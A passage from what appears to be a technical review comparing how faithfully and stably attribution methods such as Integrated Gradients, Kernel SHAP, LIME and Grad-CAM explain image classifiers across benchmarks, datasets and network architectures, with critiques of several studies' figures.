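| MorphoSHAP | 0.126 / 0.876 | 0.131 / 0.881 | 0.165 / 0.892 | 0.097 / 0.845 |

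The rectangle tree is almost certainly Partition SHAP. Prabhakaran and colleagues name an axis-aligned PartitionSHAP among their baselines. Their result tables have no row with that name, but they do have one called "SHAP-BPT (AA)", and Rashid and colleagues use "AA" for the rectangles of SHAP's partition explainer.

In the published averages, Integrated Gradients scores best on deletion, followed by Kernel SHAP and then rectangles. The order is reversed on insertion.

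The published averages mostly reflect ResNet-50. For all five methods, they are within 0.002 of a weighted average of about 83% ResNet-50, 15% ConvNeXt-Tiny and 2% ViT-B/16, probably because the networks were tested on different numbers of images. If the networks are weighted equally, the deletion scores are 0.238 for Kernel SHAP and 0.241 for rectangles, so the difference between the two nearly disappears. Rectangles still have the better average insertion score, 0.794 to 0.743, but they score 0.120 higher than Kernel SHAP on ResNet-50 and 0.047 lower on ViT-B/16.

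The comparison of the two trees agrees with the earlier study. Rashid and colleagues also found that with ResNet-50, rectangles did better than colour trees on insertion but worse on deletion, and that with ViT-B/16, colour trees did better. The pattern is more credible because two research groups found it.

Scores also vary widely from image to image, so the method with the better average will often score worse on a particular image. The standard deviations for Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and rectangles are 0.295, 0.173 and 0.126 for insertion, and 0.182, 0.163 and 0.217 for deletion. If the scores of Kernel SHAP and rectangles were independent and roughly normally distributed, rectangles would have the better insertion score on about 70% of images and the worse deletion score on about 58%. The real shares may be higher, because an image that is easy for one method tends to be easy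 for the other.

Prabhakaran and colleagues scored Integrated Gradients on single pixels, Kernel SHAP on superpixels and MorphoSHAP on shapes. They define the curve over the number of regions, not the share of the image. Suppose an image has six shapes, one covering 60% of it, and the model's score is 1 when that shape is completely visible and 0 otherwise. If MorphoSHAP ranks this shape first, the model's score reaches 1 after one of six steps, and the insertion score is 0.92. A pixel map that ranks the same 60% first points to the same part of the image, but it needs 60% of its steps to reach 1, so its insertion score is 0.40.

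MorphoSHAP has another advantage in this test. Pixels outside all its shapes stay visible throughout, so its insertion curve may start with part of the photograph already visible. This makes its lead over the other methods hard to interpret. The comparison between Kernel SHAP and rectangles is somewhat fairer, though their regions also differ in size and number.

### Other images and the price of each method

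Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,000 test images from each of four other collections: Galaxy10 (galaxies), EuroSAT (satellite images), Waterbirds (birds in front of land or water) and TissueMNIST (tissue cells). Each table cell again shows the deletion score, then the insertion score, both averaged over the networks.

| Method | Galaxy10 | EuroSAT | Waterbirds | TissueMNIST |
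|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.147 / 0.572 | 0.197 / 0.277 | 0.312 / 0.818 | 0.170 / 0.215 |
| Kernel SHAP, 50 superpixels | 0.138 / 0.776 | 0.364 / 0.616 | 0.337 / 0.890 | 0.157 / 0.445 |
| Rectangle tree | 0.083 / 0.843 | 0.384 / 0.683 | 0.280 / 0.889 | 0.143 / 0.552 |
| Colour tree | 0.074 / 0.811 | 0.330 / 0.633 | 0.292 / 0.907 | 0.139 / 0.452 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.116 / 0.876 | 0.116 / 0.885 | 0.257 / 0.889 | 0.144 / 0.820 |

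On EuroSAT, the two scores again rank the first three methods in opposite orders. On Galaxy10 and TissueMNIST, both rank rectangles first, Kernel SHAP second and Integrated Gradients last. Subtracting deletion from insertion, as Blücher and colleagues recommend, gives this same order on all five datasets, including ImageNet.

Counting each network on each dataset separately gives 15 comparisons. Rectangles beat Kernel SHAP in 12 of them on insertion and 11 on deletion. Kernel SHAP beats Integrated Gradients on insertion in 13 comparisons but loses to it on deletion in 11. Kernel SHAP's advantage over Integrated Gradients also depends on the network. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, insertion minus deletion is 0.522 for Kernel SHAP and 0.255 for Integrated Gradients. With ViT-B/16, the values are 0.527 and 0.517.

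Some of the Integrated Gradients results look doubtful. The published Waterbirds deletion average is 0.312, which is impossible if the scores for the three networks are 0.260, 0.143 and 0.269. With ResNet-50, the deletion and insertion scores are also identical to each other on both EuroSAT (0.138) and TissueMNIST (0.187), as are their standard deviations. Either the Integrated Gradients maps ordered the pixels no better than chance in both cases, or someone copied a number into the wrong column.

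Slower methods did not consistently score better in this study. Integrated Gradients was the slowest of the timed methods and had the lowest insertion score on ImageNet. Grad-CAM took 0.02 seconds per image, about a fortieth of Kernel SHAP's time. It scored 0.253 on deletion and 0.685 on insertion, not far behind Kernel SHAP's 0.223 and 0.736.

The choice of regions made a larger difference. Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran Kernel SHAP on regions from Otsu's method, which splits an image into dark and bright parts at a single threshold. With the same nominal budget, Kernel SHAP scored 0.406 on deletion and 0.553 on insertion with these regions, compared with 0.223 and 0.736 with superpixels. The estimator was the same, so extra samples could not have closed the gap. Some of the gap may again come from scoring each version in its own regions.

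Møller and colleagues avoided that problem by scoring all methods pixel by pixel on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their faithfulness score is the insertion score, computed with a blurred filler, minus the deletion score, computed with a filler of zeros. The table includes Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (one gradient) | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 |
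| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |

Extra computation can raise faithfulness substantially, barely change it or lower it, depending on the network. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients took seven times as long as a single gradient and raised the faithfulness score by only 0.001. On ConvNeXt, it took nine times as long and more than doubled the score. RISE took about 200 times as long as Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50. It scored much higher than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 and VGG16, but lower on ConvNeXt and ViT.

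The ranking also depends on the combination of fillers. On ConvNeXt, Integrated Gradients scores higher than RISE, 0.332 to 0.253, when insertion uses blur and deletion uses zeros. When insertion and deletion use the same filler, RISE scores higher with all three fillers: 0.267 to 0.191 with zeros, 0.198 to 0.160 with blur and 0.266 to 0.138 with noise. The mixed score probably favors scattered pixel maps, which do well on deletion with zeros and lose less on insertion when the starting image is blurred.

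### Ten measures, but only ten samples

Guo and colleagues scored 14 existing methods and their own DeepFaith with ten faithfulness measures. Besides the scores already described, they used the following:

- Faithfulness estimate correlates attributions with drops in the target score across many images instead of within one.
- Monotonicity correlation compares the ranking of the attributions with the ranking of the variance of these drops.
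- Region perturbation is the AOPC over the whole deletion curve, and IROF is a similar area based on the relative drop.
- Positive and negative perturbation are areas under deletion curves that stop when the prediction changes significantly. The positive version removes the most important regions first, and the negative version the least important.

They also turned infidelity into a correlation, so higher is better. The arrows in the table show whether higher (↑) or lower (↓) is better.

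| Measure on ImageNet | LIME, ResNet-50 | Kernel SHAP, ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients, ResNet-50 | LIME, EfficientNet | Kernel SHAP, EfficientNet | Integrated Gradients, EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation ↑ | −0.017 | −0.015 | 0.023 | −0.008 | 0.003 | −0.016 |
| Faithfulness estimate ↑ | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.244 | 0.112 | 0.102 | 0.192 |
| Infidelity, as correlation ↑ | −0.004 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.019 | −0.030 |
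| Monotonicity correlation ↑ | 0.942 | 0.761 | 0.570 | 0.921 | 0.928 | 0.287 |
| Region perturbation ↑ | 0.573 | 0.579 | 0.666 | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.590 |
| IROF ↑ | 0.776 | 0.775 | 0.882 | 0.657 | 0.772 | 0.848 |
| Deletion ↓ | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.078 | 0.231 | 0.158 | 0.103 |
| Positive perturbation ↓ | 0.280 | 0.255 | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.245 | 0.186 |
| Insertion ↑ | 0.562 | 0.435 | 0.368 | 0.593 | 0.554 | 0.397 |
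| Negative perturbation ↑ | 0.498 | 0.344 | 0.256 | 0.542 | 0.400 | 0.274 |

Integrated Gradients beats both masking methods on deletion and loses to both on insertion, as in the MorphoSHAP study. The same happens on retinal scans with ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, but with DeiT, a vision transformer, Kernel SHAP beats Integrated Gradients on both scores.

Guo and colleagues summarise the ten measures by each method's average rank among the 15 methods, where 1 is best.

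| Task | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Integrated Gradients | DeepFaith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 6.6 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, DeiT | 10.7 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Retinal scans, ResNet-50 | 9.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Retinal scans, EfficientNet | 8.1 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Retinal scans, DeiT | 12.3 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 3.4 |

Integrated Gradients ranks ahead of LIME in five of the six tasks and ahead of Kernel SHAP in four. But LIME and Kernel SHAP had only ten samples per image, far too few to fit a coefficient for each of the 196 patches into which DeepFaith divides an image. Integrated Gradients had 30 steps, equivalent to 60 to 90 forward passes, so it used six to nine times as much computation as either method, although it is supposed to need less. The ranks are therefore little evidence of how LIME or Kernel SHAP would perform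 with normal sample counts.

Averaging the ranks also favours methods that do well on deletion, because four of the ten measures capture much the same thing. Region perturbation is roughly the original score minus the deletion score. For the 14 existing methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50, the region perturbation and deletion scores always add up to between 0.741 and 0.744, so they must rank these methods in practically the same order. IROF and positive perturbation are further versions of the same curve. Integrated Gradients is the best of the three methods on all four measures, for both networks in the first table.

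### Explainers trained in advance

FastSHAP, Ra-NEM and DeepFaith do most of their computation in training, before the first explanation. FastSHAP is a neural network that estimates the Shapley values for an image in one pass. It is trained on many images with random coalitions to minimise the same weighted squared error that Kernel SHAP minimises separately for each image. Ra-NEM learns to rank pixels so that the insertion score is high. DeepFaith first learns to imitate maps from the 14 existing methods, then learns to make its attributions correlate with how much the model's score drops when regions are hidden.

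The compute needed for training depends on the number of masked images and the source of the target maps. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 images for ten rounds, with six masked copies of each image per round. Each of the resulting 600,000 masked images needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, so the total is at least 1.2 million forward-pass equivalents, about as many as 1,200 Kernel SHAP maps with 1,024 samples each. FastSHAP's training compute grows in the same way. A run with 10,000 images, ten rounds and 32 coalitions per image would take 3.2 million model evaluations.

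DeepFaith needs much more preparation. The times that Guo and colleagues report for the 14 methods on DeiT add up to 4.3 seconds per image, or about 24 hours for their 20,000 ImageNet photographs on one graphics card. Score-CAM, a slow variant of Grad-CAM, accounts for about 85% of that time. Scoring the maps adds more, since two of the ten measures alone require 110 masked images per map. Even excluding scoring and training, DeepFaith saves time over Integrated Gradients only after about 930,000 explanations.

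More training improves Ra-NEM's score, with diminishing returns. On ResNet-50, Møller and colleagues varied the number of masked copies per image:

| Masked copies per image | Insertion minus deletion | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 252 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 310 |
| 4 | 0.596 | 463 |
| 6 | 0.607 | 700 |
| 8 | 0.617 | 967 |

Going from four copies to eight doubles the training time, adding a few hundred seconds, and raises the score by 0.021. Five further runs with identical settings scored between 0.581 and 0.602, a spread of 0.021, so the gain could be due to chance. The score of 0.607 in the comparison with other methods is slightly above the best of these five runs.

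In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) compared FastSHAP with Kernel SHAP and three gradient-based methods on ResNet-50 classifiers for six image datasets. For each image in a calibration set, they looked for the highest attribution threshold at which the regions above it were enough to keep the predicted label. They then chose one threshold that works for a required share of these images, such as 90%, and applied it to new images. A good explainer needs only small regions to preserve the label. FastSHAP consistently did best at preserving the label and keeping the regions small.

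FastSHAP and Kernel SHAP are both designed to estimate Shapley values, so FastSHAP's lead must come from sampling error in Kernel SHAP or from differences in the regions or the value function. It does not show that Shapley values are the wrong target. With enough samples and the same regions and value function, Kernel SHAP would converge to the exact Shapley values, which a trained network can only approximate.

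### When an explainer is trained on its own score

Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM to maximise the same score they used to compare the methods, and it scored best on three of the four networks. They tested it on new images, so it had not simply memorised good rankings. This shows that rankings with higher scores exist and that a network can predict them. But optimising a score in training doesn't guarantee the highest score in use, since Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16 with 0.395, while RISE reached 0.532.

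A high score from such an explainer is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explainer that had learned to exploit masked images would also score high. A test by Møller and colleagues makes such exploitation less likely. They trained Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with noise as the only filler and tested it with blur and zeros. It scored 0.465, compared with 0.468 for the version trained on all three fillers, so it had evidently not just learned the quirks of one filler. The test cannot rule out effects that all three fillers share, such as unnatural borders between visible and hidden pixels.

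The second faithfulness measure adds less evidence. It is the share of the image that must be replaced by zeros before the predicted class changes. On ResNet-50, this share was 17% for Ra-NEM, 24% for RISE and 31% for Integrated Gradients. The measure is a point on a deletion curve, and Ra-NEM's training also used zeros as a filler, so the test was not independent.

Training on a ranking score also loses information. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-NEM's numbers order the pixels but do not measure how much each one changes the output. Completeness no longer applies, so a user cannot add up the attributions for an ear and compare the total with that for a tail. DeepFaith restricts its attributions to values between 0 and 1, so it cannot mark a region as evidence against the class.

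Guo and colleagues selected DeepFaith's training maps with the same ten measures they later used to compare it with other methods. They discarded any map that ranked in roughly the worst 13% on any one measure. That selection seems to have mattered more than directly optimising the correlation. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, DeepFaith scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.518 on insertion when it only imitated the selected maps, and 0.195 and 0.404 when it only optimised the correlation. With both, it scored 0.106 and 0.577. Optimising the correlation alone produced a faithfulness correlation of only −0.002, compared with 0.031 for the combined version.

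DeepFaith's lead on ImageNet may also be partly an artefact. Its region perturbation and deletion scores add up to 0.783 on ResNet-50 and 0.765 on EfficientNet, while the sums for all other methods are about 0.743 and 0.693. The sum should equal the classifier's average score on the original images, which does not depend on the explanation. DeepFaith therefore seems to have been scored on different images, on which the classifier was more confident. On EfficientNet, this lifts DeepFaith to second place on region perturbation, although it is eighth on deletion. If it ranked eighth on both, its average rank would worsen from 4.4 to 5.0, close to layer-wise relevance propagation's 4.9.

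Guo and colleagues justify the training with a theorem. If one map achieves the highest possible correlation for every collection of hidden sets, it also achieves the best result on all ten measures. No such map exists for many classifiers, including the toy classifier that needs both eyes and the mouth. Hiding the wall doesn't change its score, while hiding eye A or both eyes lowers it by 1. A perfect correlation therefore requires eye A alone to have the same total attribution as both eyes together, so eye B must get zero. The same argument starting with eye B gives eye A zero. But a perfect correlation also requires each eye to get more than the wall, which is impossible because attributions cannot be negative. When regions interact, the theorem guarantees nothing, and a trained explainer can fit some hidden sets better only by fitting others worse.

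## Whether rankings carry over between architectures

Nearly every benchmark of these methods includes ResNet-50, but a user may be using a VGG, a DenseNet or a transformer. The available studies suggest that rankings carry over only partly to other architectures. The clearest reversals involve methods such as Grad-CAM, which compute their maps from a network's internal layers.

### What a network's design can change

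LIME, Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP use only the classifier's outputs, and Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance, so a network's architecture affects these four methods only through the function the network learns. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation depend directly on the architecture.

Guided backpropagation can outscore plain gradients on one architecture and tie with them on another. It changes the backward pass at every ReLU, a unit that replaces negative values with zero. Vision transformers use a smooth alternative called GELU, so the method is the same as plain gradients there. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports an insertion score of 0.368 for guided backpropagation on ResNet-50, compared with 0.187 for plain gradients. On a vision transformer, both scored 0.257.

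ReLUs also affect Integrated Gradients. Each one either passes the gradient or blocks it, so a small change in the image can switch many of them and change the gradient abruptly. Kowsar and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that gradients at nearby inputs become less alike as networks get deeper, until they resemble white noise. ResNet's skip connections, which act as shortcuts for the gradient, slow this loss of similarity, as do DenseNet's direct links between layers. A network without such connections should therefore have noisier gradients than a ResNet of the same depth. VGG has none, but it is much shallower than ResNet-50, so the two effects may offset each other. Miglani and colleagues measured how much the end of the path, where the model's output is nearly flat, dominates the map, and found similar results for VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

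Pooling helps determine which pixels the gradient can reach. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, so the gradient passes only to the position that held it. VGG uses max pooling five times. ResNet-50 uses it once and otherwise shrinks its feature maps by moving filters two positions at a time. DenseNet-121 also uses it once, but then uses average pooling between blocks, which spreads the gradient evenly over each window. These differences should affect pixel-level attribution maps more than maps of large regions.

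In a transformer, attention weights add up to 1, so hiding one patch shifts weight to the others. This can create interactions between distant regions, which a linear model such as LIME's cannot represent.

Networks differ in how much masking affects them. Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50 soon changes its label when patches are blacked out. This makes it harder to distinguish attribution methods with a deletion test. Kowsar and colleagues included a version of Integrated Gradients that follows random directions as a weak reference method. Its deletion score was 0.082 on ResNet-50 and 0.169 on the transformer, probably because the transformer tolerates the removal of unimportant pixels for longer, although differences in confidence may also contribute.

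### Which methods and networks the studies cover

Five benchmarks bear on the question, each with a different selection of methods and networks:

- Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight networks, seven of which are transformers or hybrids.
- Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), presented LATEC, a benchmark with 17 methods and 20 scores. For photographs and other flat images, it uses ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and the transformer DeiT.
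- Kowsar and colleagues compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions.
- Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested four methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16.
- Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, varied the images more than the network, with 14 methods on eight datasets.

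The table adds four earlier comparisons and shows only the methods and network families of interest here.

| Study | Methods | ResNet, VGG or DenseNet | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues | LIME, Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | Localisation, faithfulness, stability |
| Klein and colleagues | LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | Faithfulness, stability |
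| Kowsar and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | Faithfulness, localisation, stability |
| Gevaert and colleagues | LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients | ResNet-18, ResNet-20 | Faithfulness, stability |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | LIME, Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | Stability |
| Møller and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50, VGG16 | Faithfulness |
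| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Kernel SHAP, Partition SHAP, Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | Faithfulness |
| Rashid and colleagues | LIME, Partition SHAP | ResNet-50 | Faithfulness, localisation |
| Garreau and Mardaoui | LIME, Integrated Gradients | VGG-like, DenseNet-121 | Agreement between the two maps |

None of these studies runs all four methods on the same network, and none covers all three architecture families (ResNet, VGG and DenseNet). None tests Kernel SHAP or Partition SHAP on a VGG or a DenseNet, and none scores the faithfulness of any of the four methods on a DenseNet. The studies therefore don't directly support a claim that any one method is the most faithful across all three families.

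The closest evidence on VGG comes from Møller and colleagues. The four ready-made methods in their comparison rank in the same order on ResNet-50 and VGG16, with RISE first, then Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients and Saliency. Integrated Gradients ranks first among them on both ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, although its lead over RISE on ConvNeXt depends on the fillers. ConvNeXt has no attention, so attention cannot be the only cause of the change in ranking.

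### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues explained the predicted class for each of a fixed set of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. The networks were ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT. The methods included LIME, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (another name for Expected Gradients), Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Occlusion, RISE and four other gradient methods.

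 Two further methods, which read attention weights, ran only on ViT-B/16.

For the pointing game, the average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was only 0.17.

The two Grad-CAM variants account for much of this disagreement. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the object's box on 98% of images with ResNet-50 but on 55% with the larger EfficientViT, where a random point would do so on about 60%. EfficientViT's attention mixes information from the whole image, which flattens its last feature map, so the peak often lands off the object. Grad-CAM++ fell from 97% on ResNet-50 to 49% on ViT-B/16. It divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other. Without these two methods, the average recalculated from the published scores is about 0.6 instead of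 0.35.

Nishankar and colleagues also applied the Friedman test, which checks whether methods' ranks differ consistently across networks. With k methods and N networks, its statistic χ² also gives the average rank correlation:

average correlation = ( χ²/(k − 1) − 1 ) / (N − 1)

For k = 11 and N = 8, this reproduces the published 0.35 and gives the corresponding values for the other scores. Maximum sensitivity measures how much a map changes under slight noise, and sparseness measures how concentrated the map is.

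| Score | Average rank correlation between networks | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 0.74 | below 0.0001 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.38 | below 0.0001 |
| Pointing game | 0.35 | 0.00015 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 | 0.011 |
| Faithfulness correlation | −0.02 | 0.57 |

The two faithfulness scores are the least consistent between networks. Leaving out the Grad-CAM variants raises the agreement for the faithfulness estimate only to 0.23. The evidence that this estimate separates the methods at all is weak, with a p-value of 0.055 after correction for testing five scores. Its value for Grad-CAM also changes sign, from 0.229 on ResNet-50 to −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

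Faithfulness correlation does not separate the methods, partly because each test hides only 224 of 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and each image gets only 20 tests. Over 20 tests, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.23. The measured standard deviation across images was 0.22 to 0.25, so the score for a single image is almost entirely due to chance. Rankings would therefore agree poorly between networks even if the true order of the methods were the same on all of them.

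For LIME and Integrated Gradients, the order depends on both the network and the score:

| Network | Pointing game, LIME | Pointing game, Integrated Gradients | Faithfulness estimate, LIME | Faithfulness estimate, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.64 | −0.051 | 0.016 |
| Swin-B | 0.86 | 0.66 | −0.248 | 0.079 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.86 | 0.64 | −0.255 | 0.213 |
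| MaxViT-S | 0.80 | 0.62 | −0.162 | −0.056 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.097 | 0.076 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.038 | 0.028 |

LIME localises better on the first five networks, and on exactly those five Integrated Gradients has the better faithfulness estimate.

Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution before scoring, which puts both methods at a disadvantage. A region that strongly lowers the target score is then counted as strong evidence for the class. Hiding that region raises the score, which counts as an error in the faithfulness estimate. Grad-CAM and Saliency produce no negative values, so this step doesn't change their maps.

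It is also unclear whether the results for PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and both EfficientViTs come from 1,000 images or only 50. Of their 55 pointing game results, 53 are even hundredths, such as 0.86 or 0.90. With 50 images, every result would be a multiple of 0.02, while with 1,000, about half would round to odd hundredths. The faithfulness correlations also suggest 50 images, since their averages vary about as much as averages over 50 images would and several times more than averages over 1,000. If only 50 images were used, a difference of 0.10 on the pointing game amounts to five images.

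Nishankar and colleagues conclude that more computation does not bring higher fidelity, but they base this on a graph of running time against scores in the pointing game, which measures localisation. The relationship with running time is less clear for their faithfulness estimate. Averaged over the eight networks, Saliency scores highest, at 0.14, followed by two slow masking methods, RISE at 0.11 and Occlusion at 0.08. Integrated Gradients scores 0.05 and LIME −0.07.

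The pointing game is easy to pass even as a test of localisation, because the boxes are large. A stricter version measures the share of total attribution that falls within the object's outline. Six gradient and Grad-CAM methods were tested this way, but not LIME or Integrated Gradients, and none of the six scored above 0.60. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under noise, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

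### Insertion and deletion on three networks

Kowsar and colleagues drew 5,000 ImageNet photographs and scored only those that the network classified correctly. They conclude that rankings vary significantly with the architecture. Rank correlations calculated from their insertion and deletion scores for the 11 methods suggest more agreement than that:

| Networks compared | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
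|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ViT-Base | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 and CLIP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| ViT-Base and CLIP | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The top-ranked method still changes with the network. SmoothGrad has the highest insertion-minus-deletion score on ResNet-50 (0.481), Grad-CAM on ViT-Base (0.387), and a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on CLIP (0.329). Grad-CAM ranks second on ResNet-50 but scores only 0.136 on CLIP. The combination is in the top three on every network. Integrated Gradients alone, with 50 steps, ranks in the middle on all three, at sixth on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base and fifth on CLIP.

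The paper bases its conclusion on an average rank over six scores. Two of these, which track confidence and accuracy as the image becomes sharper, match each other exactly for every method on all three networks. They measure different things, so one set of values is probably a copy, and the average counts it twice. The average ranks also differ between the paper's summary and its detailed results. SmoothGrad on CLIP averages 2.83 in one and 5.50 in the other, and the paper recommends SmoothGrad for CLIP on natural images based on the better figure.

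Klein and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that rankings usually carry over between architectures and datasets. They measured how much each method's rank changed between two networks, averaged over datasets and scores. For most methods, switching from a convolutional network to a transformer changed the rank no more than switching between two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet. The exceptions were the Grad-CAM family and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both work with internal layers. Because this comparison only sets one change in rank against another, it doesn't show that ranks stay the same.

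Small sample counts may have made the LATEC rankings look more stable across architectures than they are. Klein and colleagues ran LIME and Kernel SHAP with only ten samples for 196 patches, as Guo and colleagues later did, and the resulting noise would keep both methods near the bottom on any network. Over the 11 faithfulness scores, LIME had an average rank of 14.7 among 17 methods and Kernel SHAP 14.3, compared with 7.5 for Integrated Gradients. Klein and colleagues advise against using LIME or Kernel SHAP for images, but they did not test either with enough samples.

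Even after averaging over networks and datasets, the rank of Integrated Gradients varied widely between scores. It ranked first on deletion, fifth on insertion, twelfth on ROAD and thirteenth on the faithfulness estimate. Averaging ranks over many scores hides this variation, which is another reason Klein and colleagues found more stability than studies that look at one score at a time. The results for each combination of method, network and dataset also come from only 50 images.

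Of the studies covered here, only the one by Prabhakaran and colleagues evaluates both Partition SHAP and Kernel SHAP. The two methods' ranking on the insertion metric reversed between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, so rankings can also change between architectures for methods that use only a network's outputs.

### Stability on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME on about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO. They altered each image by rotating, shifting, brightening or compressing it, or by adding noise, and kept only the pairs of original and altered images for which the network predicted the same class. Their stability score averages three measures of similarity between the two images' attribution maps: local structure, rank correlation, and overlap of the 100 highest values.

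| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Grad-CAM ranked first for stability in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, including those with DenseNet-121. This is the most consistent ranking in any of the five benchmarks, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that stability is not the same as faithfulness.

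The design also favours coarse maps. After rotating an image by 15 degrees, the benchmark compares the new map with the original without undoing the rotation. A precise map therefore loses points for correctly following the object, while a blurry map changes less. LIME is at a further disadvantage when the benchmark measures the overlap of the top 100 values. Each of its roughly 100 superpixels covers about 500 pixels in three colour channels, so about 1,500 values tie for first place and the choice of 100 among them is arbitrary.

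Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that the method matters about twice as much as the architecture, because Grad-CAM leads Integrated Gradients by 0.21 while the largest difference between networks for any one method is 0.09. The published averages are inconsistent with the 0.09 figure. On MS-COCO, Integrated Gradients scores 0.546 with ViT-B/16 and 0.444 on average. If the four networks count equally, the other three average 0.41, so the largest difference between networks must be at least 0.14. Grad-CAM's ImageNet scores are also inconsistent, because their average of 0.722 is below the 0.790 given for the lowest-scoring network.

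In the filtering step, shifting an image by 20 pixels preserved the prediction in only 0.1% of cases on average, and brightening it did so in 0.8%. Trained ImageNet classifiers normally keep their label under such mild changes, so the image processing was probably faulty. The overall rate of 63.3% for ImageNet is also impossible if the highest rates for the five changes are correct, since those average only 41%. The networks used for MS-COCO had a new, untrained output layer, so their maps explain scores that do not correspond to learned classes.

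### Changing the images instead of the network

A ranking may fail to carry over to another dataset even when the architecture stays the same. Gevaert and colleagues used ResNet-18 for ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365, with 256 correctly classified images from each, and smaller networks for five datasets of small images. They found that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on another, and recommended computing the scores separately for each use.

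Both the network and the data change between photographs and small images, so either could cause the differences in ranking. The three large-image datasets share an architecture, but each has its own trained network, so a change in ranking among them could come from the images, the classes or the learned weights.

Klein and colleagues found smaller differences between datasets. Integrated Gradients had an average faithfulness rank of 7 on ImageNet, 7 on retinal scans and 8 on satellite images, while LIME had 13, 14 and 13. These are again averages over 11 scores, and an average can stay constant while individual scores change.

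Gevaert and colleagues also found that methods with stronger theory and more computation do not always score better. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activations with those for one baseline, in a single pass. DeepSHAP repeats this for many baselines to approximate Shapley values, but in their tests it did no better than DeepLIFT on some datasets. Similarly, in LATEC, DeepSHAP had a better average faithfulness rank than DeepLIFT on images (4.8 versus 7.5) but a worse one on three-dimensional scans (9.4 versus 7.2) and point clouds (8.2 versus 5.8).

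### Architecture, size, accuracy and training

Two networks with different architectures usually differ in other ways too, such as size. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, ResNet-50 about 26 million and DenseNet-121 about 8 million, so a difference between their rankings could come from size alone. Nishankar and colleagues studied networks with 9 to 88 million parameters and say that their design cannot separate architecture from capacity.

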